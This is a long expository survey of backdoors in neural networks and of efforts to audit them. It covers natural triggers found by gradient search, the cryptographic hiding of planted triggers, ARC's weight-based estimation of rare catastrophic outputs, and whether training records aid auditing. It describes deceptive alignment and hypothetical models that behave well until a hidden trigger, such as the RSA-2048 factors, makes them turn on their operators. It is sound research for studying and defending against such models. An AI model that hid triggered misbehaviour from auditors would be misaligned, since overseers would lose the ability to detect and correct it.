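Larger models also have natural weaknesses, some of which work like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural backdoor as a fixed rule for changing inputs that makes a normally trained model give a chosen wrong answer. The change may be plainly visible, but a person must still be able to classify the changed inputs correctly. The rule also has to work on most inputs of at least one class, whereas an ordinary adversarial example can be specific to one input.

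In VGG16, a widely used image classifier, researchers found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made the model give the same chosen label to 93.82 per cent of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The patch covered 0.9 per cent of each image, compared with 4.6 per cent for a patch that an attacker had deliberately trained into another model. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews.

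Tao and colleagues found these triggers by optimisation. They held the network's weights fixed and adjusted the trigger in small steps to raise the score of the chosen wrong label, while penalising changes that were too large. The search needed only the model and a few ordinary inputs. They used twenty known kinds of planted backdoor to suggest what forms natural ones might take, and grouped these forms so that one search could cover several.

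Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. The total covers only the forms of backdoor the researchers searched for, so the models may contain others. The researchers also assumed that nobody had planted backdoors in the models. That seems reasonable, since the ImageNet models came from the official website of PyTorch, a popular programming library, but nobody can confirm it from the weights alone.

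They attribute the natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the network's design and the training method. Retraining the models on inputs containing the triggers removed the backdoors they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent. In earlier studies, making a model robust to tiny changes in its inputs had done little against backdoors.

### Whether origin leaves a mark

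If normally trained models have triggers, an auditor who finds one doesn't know whether somebody planted it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this question has no general answer without assumptions about the data or the attack. They study attackers who alter part of the training set rather than the weights.

In one demonstration, pictures of hats were pasted onto some of the cat photographs in a training set, which kept their correct "cat" labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. Some of the original photographs already contain hats, so a detector would have to flag some hats and not others.

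Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to plant anything, because the model has already learned a real regularity in its data that the attacker can exploit. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a standard ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a classifier more likely to label them "deer".

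Khaddaj and colleagues call planted triggers "indistinguishable" from natural features, but not in the cryptographic sense. The planted structure in a CLWE backdoor is hard to find, whereas an auditor can easily find the hat feature and see what it does. The auditor lacks a definition that separates an attack from an ordinary correlation, and more computing power would not supply one.

Existing defences get around this by making assumptions, and each assumption gives attackers a way to avoid detection. Some defences assume that altered examples form a separate group in the network's internal values, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. A third group assumes that altered examples do not help the model on clean ones, but an attacker can make them help by keeping the labels correct. Some defences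 guarantee that no small set of altered examples can change a prediction by ignoring patterns that appear in only a few examples, but real datasets contain many rare patterns that a model needs to learn.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's performance on examples with that feature improves when the training set contains one more such example. To illustrate the definition, they added a red square to 1 per cent of the images in a standard dataset, changed those images' labels to a single class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the modified dataset. They compared models whose training sets contained different numbers of red squares. An approximation of this measure that needs less computation detected several standard attacks.

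If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, an attacker could use the natural feature instead, which is an argument against singling out the planted one. This argument makes sense for an auditor who wants to prevent misuse, but it doesn't help one who needs to establish whether a supplier acted dishonestly, because the strongest feature may be innocent.

The size of the change does not reliably indicate tampering either. Goldwasser and colleagues say that natural adversarial examples need changes of length about √d, far larger than the changes their planted backdoors need. But in Vardi and colleagues' setting, where the data are almost perpendicular, the natural change does not grow in length with d. The natural patch in VGG16 was also smaller than the planted one used for comparison.

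*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) claims that all trained networks already contain internal directions that an attacker could turn into hidden triggers, but it only conjectures that auditors could not detect the result.

### How easily a search finds them

The natural triggers described so far are far from cryptographically hard to find. In the theorems about clustered data, anyone who knows the cluster centres and their labels can write down the harmful direction. In the models of Tao and colleagues, following gradients from an arbitrary starting pattern led to a working trigger. This works because a slightly better trigger slightly raises the score for the wrong label. A digital signature check provides no such signal, because it rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects a random one.

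The gap between 65 and 315 shows that an auditor still has to know what kind of trigger to look for. Most of the scanners that produced the lower figure also used optimisation, but they searched a narrower range of changes. Widening the search is much easier than breaking a lattice problem, though an auditor can never be sure that it covers every form of trigger.

The totals also reflect a selection effect, because researchers find natural triggers by gradient search. A trained network could contain other triggers that gradients do not lead to, and these would not be counted. On small networks, an auditor could estimate how common they are by running an exact verifier on the cases where gradient search finds nothing. The verification results on trained sentence classifiers suggest that this is feasible for small networks, but it is not yet feasible for large models.

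The balance could also change if engineers trained a network against an auditor's detector, because the gradients would then reward whatever the detector missed.

### Recovering training data and weights

The KKT conditions that make trained networks fragile also let outsiders recover some of the training data. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* for binary classifiers trained on standard image datasets. In some cases, they reconstructed a significant fraction of the training images from the weights alone.

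The method uses the equation that expresses each weight vector as a sum of training examples, each multiplied by a coefficient. Anyone with the network knows the weights but not the examples or coefficients. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) explains that the conditions provide an objective for a search for inputs that would account for the trained weights. A rough count shows why this can work. A network with 3,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has 3 million first-layer weights, each of which gives one equation, while 500 training images of that size contain only 1.5 million unknown numbers. The equations are not simple to solve, but they can contain enough information to determine many of the images.

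The original method worked only with unusual starting weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) removes this limitation for networks trained with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It also extends the method to more than two classes.

Haim and colleagues present their result as a privacy risk, but it also bears on whether trained networks resemble cryptographically hard ones. A trained first layer can retain a detailed, recoverable record of its training examples, whereas the random first layers in the planting theorems contain no such record because training never changes them. An auditor who recovers the training images still doesn't learn how the network behaves on very different inputs. The equation also holds only approximately after any finite amount of training, and its proof applies only to networks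 whose output scales in a simple way when all their weights are scaled together.

Outsiders can also recover weights by choosing their queries, as in the earlier wave network example. When the hidden units have different weights, an outsider can query points along a line through the input space, find where the slope of the output changes, and calculate each unit's weights from the change.

This is weaker evidence about training than image reconstruction is, because it also works on one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that training did not produce. It can also miss the narrow bump between 1 and 1.02, because the slope is zero on both sides and someone who compares the slopes at 0 and 5 has no reason to look in between. An attacker would mainly use a recovered copy to run a gradient search for triggers without access to the original weights.

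### Whether trained networks are "punctured and obfuscated"

In 2024, ARC suggested that trained networks might be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. ARC was discussing the proof by Christiano and colleagues that an attacker can defeat every efficient run-time detector. In the proof, the attacker takes a function whose outputs look random and changes it at a single input, which cryptographers call puncturing. The attacker then obfuscates the program so that nobody can efficiently tell it was changed.

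ARC is concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is being trained, and behaves differently when it sees signs that training is over. The trigger would then be a situation the system recognises, rather than a patch or a word.

The idea of informal puncturing has some support. ARC argues that training would remove any bad behaviour that appeared often during it, so any that survives must be rare. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features appear in only a few training examples, and a model that learns them has in effect learned exceptions. But the natural triggers that researchers have found are broad weaknesses rather than isolated exceptions, so they are a poor match for a puncture. The patch in VGG16 works on almost any image, and the vector in Frei and colleagues' theorem works on almost any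 new example.

The case for informal obfuscation is weaker. It rests on the fact that people struggle to reverse-engineer trained networks, which doesn't show that an algorithm can't find their triggers. Tao and colleagues found hundreds of triggers without explaining how any of the models worked, and Haim and colleagues recovered training images without interpreting individual hidden units. Both searches had an exact target, such as a chosen wrong label or an equation that the weights should satisfy. Auditors have no such target for deceptive behaviour, so they may fail to find it even in a network that isn't obfuscated.

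ARC's suggestion would have stronger support if a normally trained network had a rare bad behaviour that its developers could demonstrate but skilled auditors, given the weights and ample computing time, could not find. None of these studies of natural triggers reports such a case, and their methods would be unlikely to produce one, because they search for triggers and report the ones they find.

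## Can estimates derived from the weights do the work of a worst-case guarantee?

An auditor who can't find a trigger may still want to know how often a network misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing methods that estimate this from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. For networks with random weights, these estimates can be much more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing. But an estimate can be very close to the true rate and still miss a trigger that almost no input contains, so these methods don't give a worst-case guarantee. No one has shown that they work on realistic trained networks either.

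### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate by assuming that separate things are unrelated. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a way to make this reasoning precise. Their heuristic arguments assume independence wherever nobody knows of a connection, and anyone can revise an estimate by pointing one out.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 if A and B are both true and B and C are both true. If each of the three is independently true half the time, each pair holds a quarter of the time, and multiplying those two probabilities gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because B appears in both pairs. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

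Where independence does hold, the approach can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by direct sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. An auditor who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability from roughly a million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

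ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network. ARC has no formal definition, but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an average of zero for a function of 20 bits, but the function outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only the hundred known cases out of 1,048,576, giving about 0.0001, unless there were a structural reason to expect more. This seems perverse for an ordinary function, but it makes more sense for an AI system that might behave well only during tests, because a hundred good results from such a system are poor evidence about how it behaves otherwise.

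### The average output of a one-hidden-layer network

For a network with one hidden layer and standard Gaussian inputs, an auditor can calculate the average output exactly. The simplest case is a single unit with no bias, ReLU(w·x). Here w·x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation |w|, the length of w. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, which leaves an average of |w|/√(2π), or about 0.399 times |w|. If w = (3, 4), its length is 5 and the average is about 1.995.

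The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, however closely the units are related. The whole network's average is therefore:

average of f = (a₁|w₁| + … + aₖ|wₖ|)/√(2π)

This formula depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors, so nothing hidden in the weights can make it wrong. If a unit has bias b, its average becomes |w|φ(b/|w|) + bΦ(b/|w|), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

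The formula works just as well on the networks that encode 3SAT puzzles. Each variable adds about 0.465 to the average output, and each clause about three different variables subtracts about 0.107. For the puzzle with three variables and two clauses, the average is 3 × 0.465 − 2 × 0.107, or about 1.18. But the calculation uses only the number of variables and clauses, so two puzzles of the same size have exactly the same average even if only one has a solution.

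An auditor would learn more from a different average, the probability of a catastrophe. To define it, ARC imagines attaching a "catastrophe detector" to a model that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, then averaging the results. For a puzzle network with n variables, a simple substitute for the detector subtracts n − 1 from the output and applies ReLU. If the puzzle has no solution, the result is always zero, because a failed clause always lowers the output by at least 1, either through its penalty or because avoiding the penalty requires moving inputs away from 1 and −1. If there is a solution, the result is positive near it. The average is therefore above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether it is zero is as hard as 3SAT.

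The exact formula no longer helps, because the detector adds a second hidden layer. The input to that layer is a sum of many ReLU units, which generally doesn't follow a bell curve.

An accurate estimate may reveal little about whether a bad input exists. In the small puzzle, which has six solutions, about one Gaussian input in nine produces a positive result. In a puzzle with 100 variables and a single solution, fewer than one in 10¹⁸⁹ does. An estimate of zero is then off by too little to matter for almost any purpose, but it wrongly implies that no bad input exists, when someone who knows the solution can still enter it.

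### What it means to match sampling

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that compares mechanistic estimates with sampling. If an auditor runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the conjecture, for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same time, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights.

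If the estimator were tested on only one question about a network, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

ARC believes the principle because a departure from a naive estimate must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 per cent of inputs when a naive argument predicts 50 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the example with B, and the explanation can include this fact. Another is that only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then identifies the ten bits, and the estimator checks the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it assumes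 the rest are evenly split and does slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that estimators can match sampling in general.

Matching sampling is a weak standard for rare events. If an event has probability p, sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error of about p/N. Always answering "zero" gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. An estimator could therefore meet the standard while ignoring every event with probability below 1/N. ARC hopes for much more, and expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would far outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones. The safety application depends on this expectation, but the principle doesn't imply it.

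The basic principle also concerns only whether an explanation exists. For a network with a planted backdoor, the explanation might have to include the tamperer's secret key, which the auditor doesn't have. ARC has a second version of the principle in which another program builds the explanation while the network trains.

### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation is the method that has made the most progress on deeper networks. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how quantities vary, separately and together. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe relationships among three or more quantities that pairwise comparisons miss, and they are all zero for Gaussian quantities.

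A small network with two hidden layers shows why covariances are useful. The input x is a standard Gaussian, the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a unit in the second layer applies ReLU to the first value minus the second. That difference always equals x, so the true average output is 0.399. An estimator that assumes the two first-layer units are independent adds their variances, gets a variance of 0.68 for the difference, and estimates the average output as 0.33. But the two units are never both active, and their covariance is −0.159. Including it raises the variance to 1 and gives the correct average.

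Cumulant propagation does this systematically. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer from those of the layer before. Exact rules give the cumulants of weighted sums. For ReLU, the method substitutes a polynomial that fits it well over the unit's usual range of inputs. The user chooses the highest order of cumulant to track. Higher orders give more accurate estimates on wide networks but take more computing, because the number of combinations of units grows quickly with the order.

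Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove that this works for random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. In an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The theorem covers MLPs with n units per layer, a fixed number of layers, independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². When ε² is about 1/n² or smaller, the best version of their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width n.

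The proof requires polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLU. Wu and colleagues think the proof would extend to other activation functions with more work. It also bounds the error only on average over random choices of the weights. The theorem therefore allows a small share of networks to have much larger errors, and an adversary would look for those networks.

Wu and colleagues tested the estimates on networks with up to 256 units per layer, comparing them with averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants. The theory predicts that wider networks would restore the advantage, but Wu and colleagues don't know whether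 any such method can stay as efficient as sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current program spends most of its running time on auxiliary steps that make up a small fraction of those operations, though Wu and colleagues expect better engineering would fix this.

### Estimating rare events

An auditor cares more about rare outputs than about the average. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines low probability estimation as efficiently estimating the probability that a model's output has some property, when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling to detect.

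Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, counting the threshold as one. The algorithm used about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples, and that many samples would usually miss an event with a probability well below one in 5,695. At probabilities of about one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was still less than 30 per cent of the probability. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

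This is an advance over waiting for a bad output to appear. But the rare events in the test were extreme values of networks in which nobody had hidden anything. In a wide random network, a unit's input is the sum of many small contributions, and a value above 3 occurs when unusually many of them have the same sign. Means, variances and a few higher cumulants describe that kind of event well.

Estimates derived from the weights can miss a carefully arranged pattern. Take 24 fair coin flips, written as +1 and −1, and let a 25th value be their product. Any 24 of these 25 values are independent, so the connection appears only when all 25 are considered together. A method that tracks groups of up to four would treat the values as unrelated and estimate that the product of all 25 is −1 half the time, when it is always +1. This pattern is easy to compute, and an auditor given an explanation that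 mentions it could correct the estimate at once. An auditor without the explanation has to find the pattern first.

ARC has also tested low probability estimation on language models, by estimating how often a small transformer's top choice for the next word is a particular rare one. One method, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweights them to correct for the change. An input that is a thousand times more likely under the altered distribution counts a thousandth as much. The other method, activation extrapolation, is closer to ARC's ideas. It uses the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to estimate how often those values would be extreme enough to produce the rare output. Importance sampling performed better, which David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, considers a negative but inconclusive result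 for ARC's approach.

### From random weights to trained ones

Cumulant propagation's estimates change smoothly with the weights, so it can also guide training. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, both with four hidden layers. At each step, they adjusted the small network to lower its estimated error, without running any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient training with a similar amount of arithmetic. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the small network stopped being random as it learned.

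The same problem arises for a network with one hidden layer when training has set its output weights. ARC studied a version in which the first layer is random and very wide, gradient training adjusts the second layer, and a further activation function acts on the output. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because for badly chosen output weights the largest cumulants may be high-order ones, and dropping them can make the estimate very inaccurate. ARC's alternative is to give the estimator extra information about the network's structure, as tables of numbers that another program could collect during training. By late 2025, ARC had worked out how to supply the tables but had not found an efficient way to calculate the answer from them in general.

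Wu and colleagues suggest that an estimator for trained networks might split the weights into a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the error, and a random part that existing methods can handle. They leave the details to future work. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher admits that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. The researcher also accepts that if someone deliberately obfuscated a model's weights, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

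For now, the guarantees apply only to random networks, which nobody needs to audit because they do no useful work and there is no reason to expect them to contain backdoors. The results are still evidence on one disputed point, because they show that an algorithm can outperform sampling on a large, irregular network without any human understanding how it works.

### Does every surprising fact have an explanation?

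ARC's programme assumes that whenever a naive estimate fails badly, there is an explanation short enough to be useful. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has stated a similar idea, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, for example, but mathematicians would be astonished if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of them for no reason.

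ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about randomly built logical circuits. The version for neural networks concerns a network that takes 2n bits and produces n numbers. Call an input bad if all n numbers it produces are negative. In a random network, each number is negative about half the time, so a given input is bad with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs, so the expected number of bad ones is 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 1,024. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, a random network would have no bad inputs with probability about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

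Suppose that a particular network nevertheless has no bad inputs. An auditor can check this by running every input when n = 10, but when n = 100 there are 2²⁰⁰ inputs. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program, called a verifier, that reads the network and a proposed explanation, then accepts or rejects. The verifier must accept some explanation of moderate length for every network with no bad inputs, and must reject every explanation for 99 per cent of random networks.

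The conjecture is plausible because its threshold is 99 per cent rather than 100. At 100 per cent, the circuit version would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply that every 3SAT formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this. At 99 per cent, the conjecture requires only a kind of explanation that few random circuits have.

This relaxation is also why such a verifier would not give a worst-case guarantee. In the circuit version, a bad input is one that ends in n zeros and gives an output that also ends in n zeros. A random circuit on 3n bits has 2ⁿ bad inputs on average and almost certainly has at least one. ARC describes circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the rest. These have the same average, but their bad inputs come in blocks of 2ⁿ, because changing the first n bits of an input never affects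 whether it is bad. Each circuit has one block on average, and about 37 per cent of them have none. The verifier has to accept every circuit that has no bad inputs, and no visible feature distinguishes those from the others. ARC therefore expects it to accept on the basis of the unchanged bits alone, in which case it would also accept the 63 per cent that do have bad inputs.

Paul Christiano, who raised the question and co-wrote the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, bases his case on the history of mathematics and physics. He argues that calculations and simulations often surprise people, but that in essentially every case people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to agree with what they observed. He thinks neural networks differ from the systems studied in those fields only in being far more complex.

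The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture because he suspects that when a network has no bad inputs despite the odds, there may typically be no short explanation that anyone could check. He still likes the question, because either answer would reveal something about how much anyone can learn from a network's weights. If the conjecture is false, networks that no adversary designed could have important properties that no efficient check can confirm, even with the best possible hint.

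The history of mathematics may be a biased sample, since people tend to remember and publish the surprises they managed to explain. Many coincidences also need no explanation. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, notes that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each ought to occur 1 per cent of the time, around ten should occur by chance. The principle applies only when a coincidence is far too unlikely to expect by chance, given the number of places to look for one.

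### Which random networks behave randomly

The neural-network version makes sense only if random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. The expected number of bad inputs is 1,024 whether or not the outputs are independent, but the probability of having none depends heavily on independence. In the most extreme case, a network would give outputs with the same signs on every input. It would then have no bad inputs 1,023 times out of 1,024 and more than a million the remaining time, so a network with no bad inputs would be unremarkable.

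Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, identify which activation functions avoid this. They track how the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs, averaged over the random weights, changes from layer to layer. With a suitable scale for the weights, the correlation approaches zero in deep, wide networks exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard Gaussian inputs.

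ReLU fails this test because its average is 1/√(2π), which also appears in the formula for the mean output. Two inputs at right angles have a correlation of zero, but it rises to about 0.32 after one layer of ReLU units, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from every unit's output solves the problem. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

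Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose random networks with activation functions of this kind as the setting for the conjecture. They ignore some effects that become small as the width grows, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. The result concerns deep networks, so it doesn't show that a one-hidden-layer network behaves like a random function. It also isn't evidence for or against the conjecture.

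### A trigger that no estimate would notice

Christiano once described an AI system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge and that nobody is known to have factored. The system can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but neither it nor its developers can find the right ones. Eventually somebody with enough computing power will factor the number, and the system will see the result and turn against the people who run it.

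Matolcsi uses this example to argue that even a perfect estimator might not help. A random 1,024-bit string has roughly a one in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being a particular prime factor. On any input distribution that the developers can write down and sample from, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be correct but astronomically small. ARC wants to train models to reduce this estimate, but much larger errors would obscure such a small contribution, so training would be unlikely to remove the behaviour.

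ARC accepts that this is a problem and responds that the distribution has to be flexible enough to include inputs nobody can generate. Someone can describe "two numbers whose product is RSA-2048" without knowing the numbers, and an estimator that reasons about structure might be able to work out what the model would do on such an input. Matolcsi knew of no concrete proposal for doing this.

*Where did D go?* raises a related objection, that ARC's formal results all fix the input distribution before the estimator runs. It compares this to a hidden flaw in software whose author knows something about the conditions of use that the tester doesn't. For instance, if test sensors report three significant figures and deployed ones report four, a model could misbehave only on four-figure readings, and an accurate estimate for the test conditions would not reveal the problem.

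Using real inputs creates a different difficulty, because their properties may be correlated. Suppose a model misbehaves when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled messages. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion messages. But people who write unkind messages may also be more likely to write untrue ones, in which case the true figure could be thousands of times higher. Matolcsi points out that this correlation is a fact about people, so no analysis of the weights is sure to reveal it. ARC responded that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned about the world. After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant.

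He also doubts that the method can ever handle realistic questions. One of his examples is how likely a chatbot, given ten random English words, is to write at least a hundred words that end in a death threat. This could happen in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and answered some of these objections. One was about facts that nothing inside a model explains. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and an explanation of the model has to take that as given. Matolcsi worried that if ARC accepted some facts without explanation, it would have no principled reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way.

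Christiano replies that ARC now treats computation and data differently. Everything that happens in a purely computational system should have an explanation, including how much a chess program's chance of winning drops if it loses its queen. ARC aims to predict that drop from the program itself more accurately than it could by playing out a number of games. Only facts about data from an unknown source need to come from observation, and ARC looks for the simplest set of these facts from which the model's behaviour follows. The set could include the simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it should not include "this model always behaves well", because that is about as complicated as the model itself.

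Matolcsi had also argued that ARC had no way to decide which of a model's many features were worth explaining. Christiano says ARC no longer needs to make that decision. It now looks for one explanation of the whole model, roughly as large as the model, that helps answer typical questions about it. The explanation can leave out unimportant details because the estimator can compute them if given more time. A very specific question may need additional advice.

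These replies make the programme easier to test, which Christiano presents as their main merit. They address what an explanation should contain, but they don't solve the problem of the RSA-2048 trigger. An auditor would still have to ask a question that directs the estimator to the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't suspect the trigger has no reason to ask it.

Christiano separates the programme into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within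 six to twelve months.

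## Does the record of training reveal what the finished weights conceal?

Anyone who plants a cryptographic backdoor in a network has to keep something secret, such as a direction hidden in a layer of random weights. A developer who trains a network in the ordinary way can save the data, the random choices and the intermediate weights, and give them all to an auditor. This training record may make it possible to audit a network that can't be audited from its finished weights alone. Auditors can already use parts of the record to rule out some kinds of tampering, but nobody yet knows how to turn the record of a large training run into an account of what the network will do.

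### The secret that ordinary training lacks

In Christiano and colleagues' proof about run-time detectors, the attacker uses a secret key to generate the original function, then changes its output on a single input, the trigger. A defender who has the key can compute the original function's output on any input and compare it with the altered program's output. The two outputs differ only on the trigger, so the defender can easily detect it.

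In 2024 ARC saw this as a reason for hope about trained networks, because their developers can observe the whole training process as well as its result. It suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender also receives a trace of the attacker's computation. But a training record can be enormous and may have no single entry that works like a key, which is short and which the defender knows exactly how to use.

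AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is an extreme case of a network whose training can be fully specified. It had no outside training data, so, as ARC points out, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, is in principle enough to determine everything about it.

Most networks have a less complete history. Language models learn from text that other people wrote, and engineers often start from a network that someone else trained. If one of those people planted something, the developer's record will include the planted material but not the key.

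### Why the finished weights may not be enough

Indistinguishability obfuscation is the main reason to think that no efficient method can audit every network from its finished weights alone. It guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart, but a short argument shows that it can also hide a trigger.

Take a public function G that stretches a random string of 100 bits into 200 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Now compare three programs of equal size, each of which takes a 100-bit input:

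- Program A always outputs 0.
- Program B outputs 1 if G(input) equals a stored string of 200 random bits, and 0 otherwise.
- Program C outputs 1 if G(input) equals a stored string that its author made by applying G to a secret input s, and 0 otherwise.

G has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, but there are 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits, so the string stored in program B is almost certainly not an output of G. In that case B always outputs 0, just like A, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated forms apart. B and C differ only in where their stored strings came from, and no efficient test can detect that either. So no efficient auditor can distinguish the obfuscated form of A, which has no trigger, from that of C, which has the trigger s, though an auditor who had watched the author choose s would know the trigger.

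The same argument applies to networks, because they can carry out the same computations as logical circuits. ARC's 2026 overview describes obfuscation as hiding everything about a program except its behaviour. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program, but the argument about A, B and C needs only the weaker definition of obfuscation.

Nobody expects gradient training to produce obfuscated programs of this kind, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the existing constructions as far from practical. The argument rules out only a method that works on every possible set of weights. A method for trained networks has to rely on something that distinguishes them from arbitrary networks, and how they were trained is an obvious candidate.

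### From a record to advice

As of June 2026, ARC plans to watch training, note each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and pass it as advice to an estimator that predicts the network's behaviour without sampling. The estimators that Wu and colleagues built for random networks work without this advice because those networks have no learned structure. For a trained network, the developer would use the advice to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, then train the network to reduce that estimate.

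In one of ARC's examples, a model learns a scientific fact unknown to humans, such as that a certain compound improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer. People judging the model's proposals would see only a better refrigerator. ARC hopes that whenever training adds a fact to the model, the monitoring process will add the same fact to the advice, so that the estimator can account for the damage. ARC considers extracting all such facts from a finished model completely infeasible, for cryptographic reasons, but thinks collecting them during training is probably possible.

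The advice would have to be quick to use as well as complete. AlphaZero's short program and seed determine its weights, but the obvious way to use them is to repeat all of the training. ARC speculates that good advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. It also sees a possible connection between watching a network form and finding a short description of a process that would produce it, though it doesn't fully understand this connection.

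A contributor to the discussion of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives a reason to think that gradient training could find the explanation too. A language model has no room to store separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so training pushes it towards a general rule, but it memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack". The training error determines which facts the model derives and which it memorises, without anyone specifying them. An explanation that developed alongside the model might end up with the same division. Deliberate deception would result from the model's reasoning and not from a memorised fact, so the explanation would have to account for it.

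The reply in that discussion is that gradient training makes these choices well because good ones improve the model's performance, whereas an explanation has to cover hidden deception even though covering it does nothing for performance. The explanation also has to avoid wasting capacity on countless other details that don't affect performance. Christiano's later plan to explain the whole model would avoid having to choose, but only if the explanation is exhaustive.

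### What researchers have seen form during training

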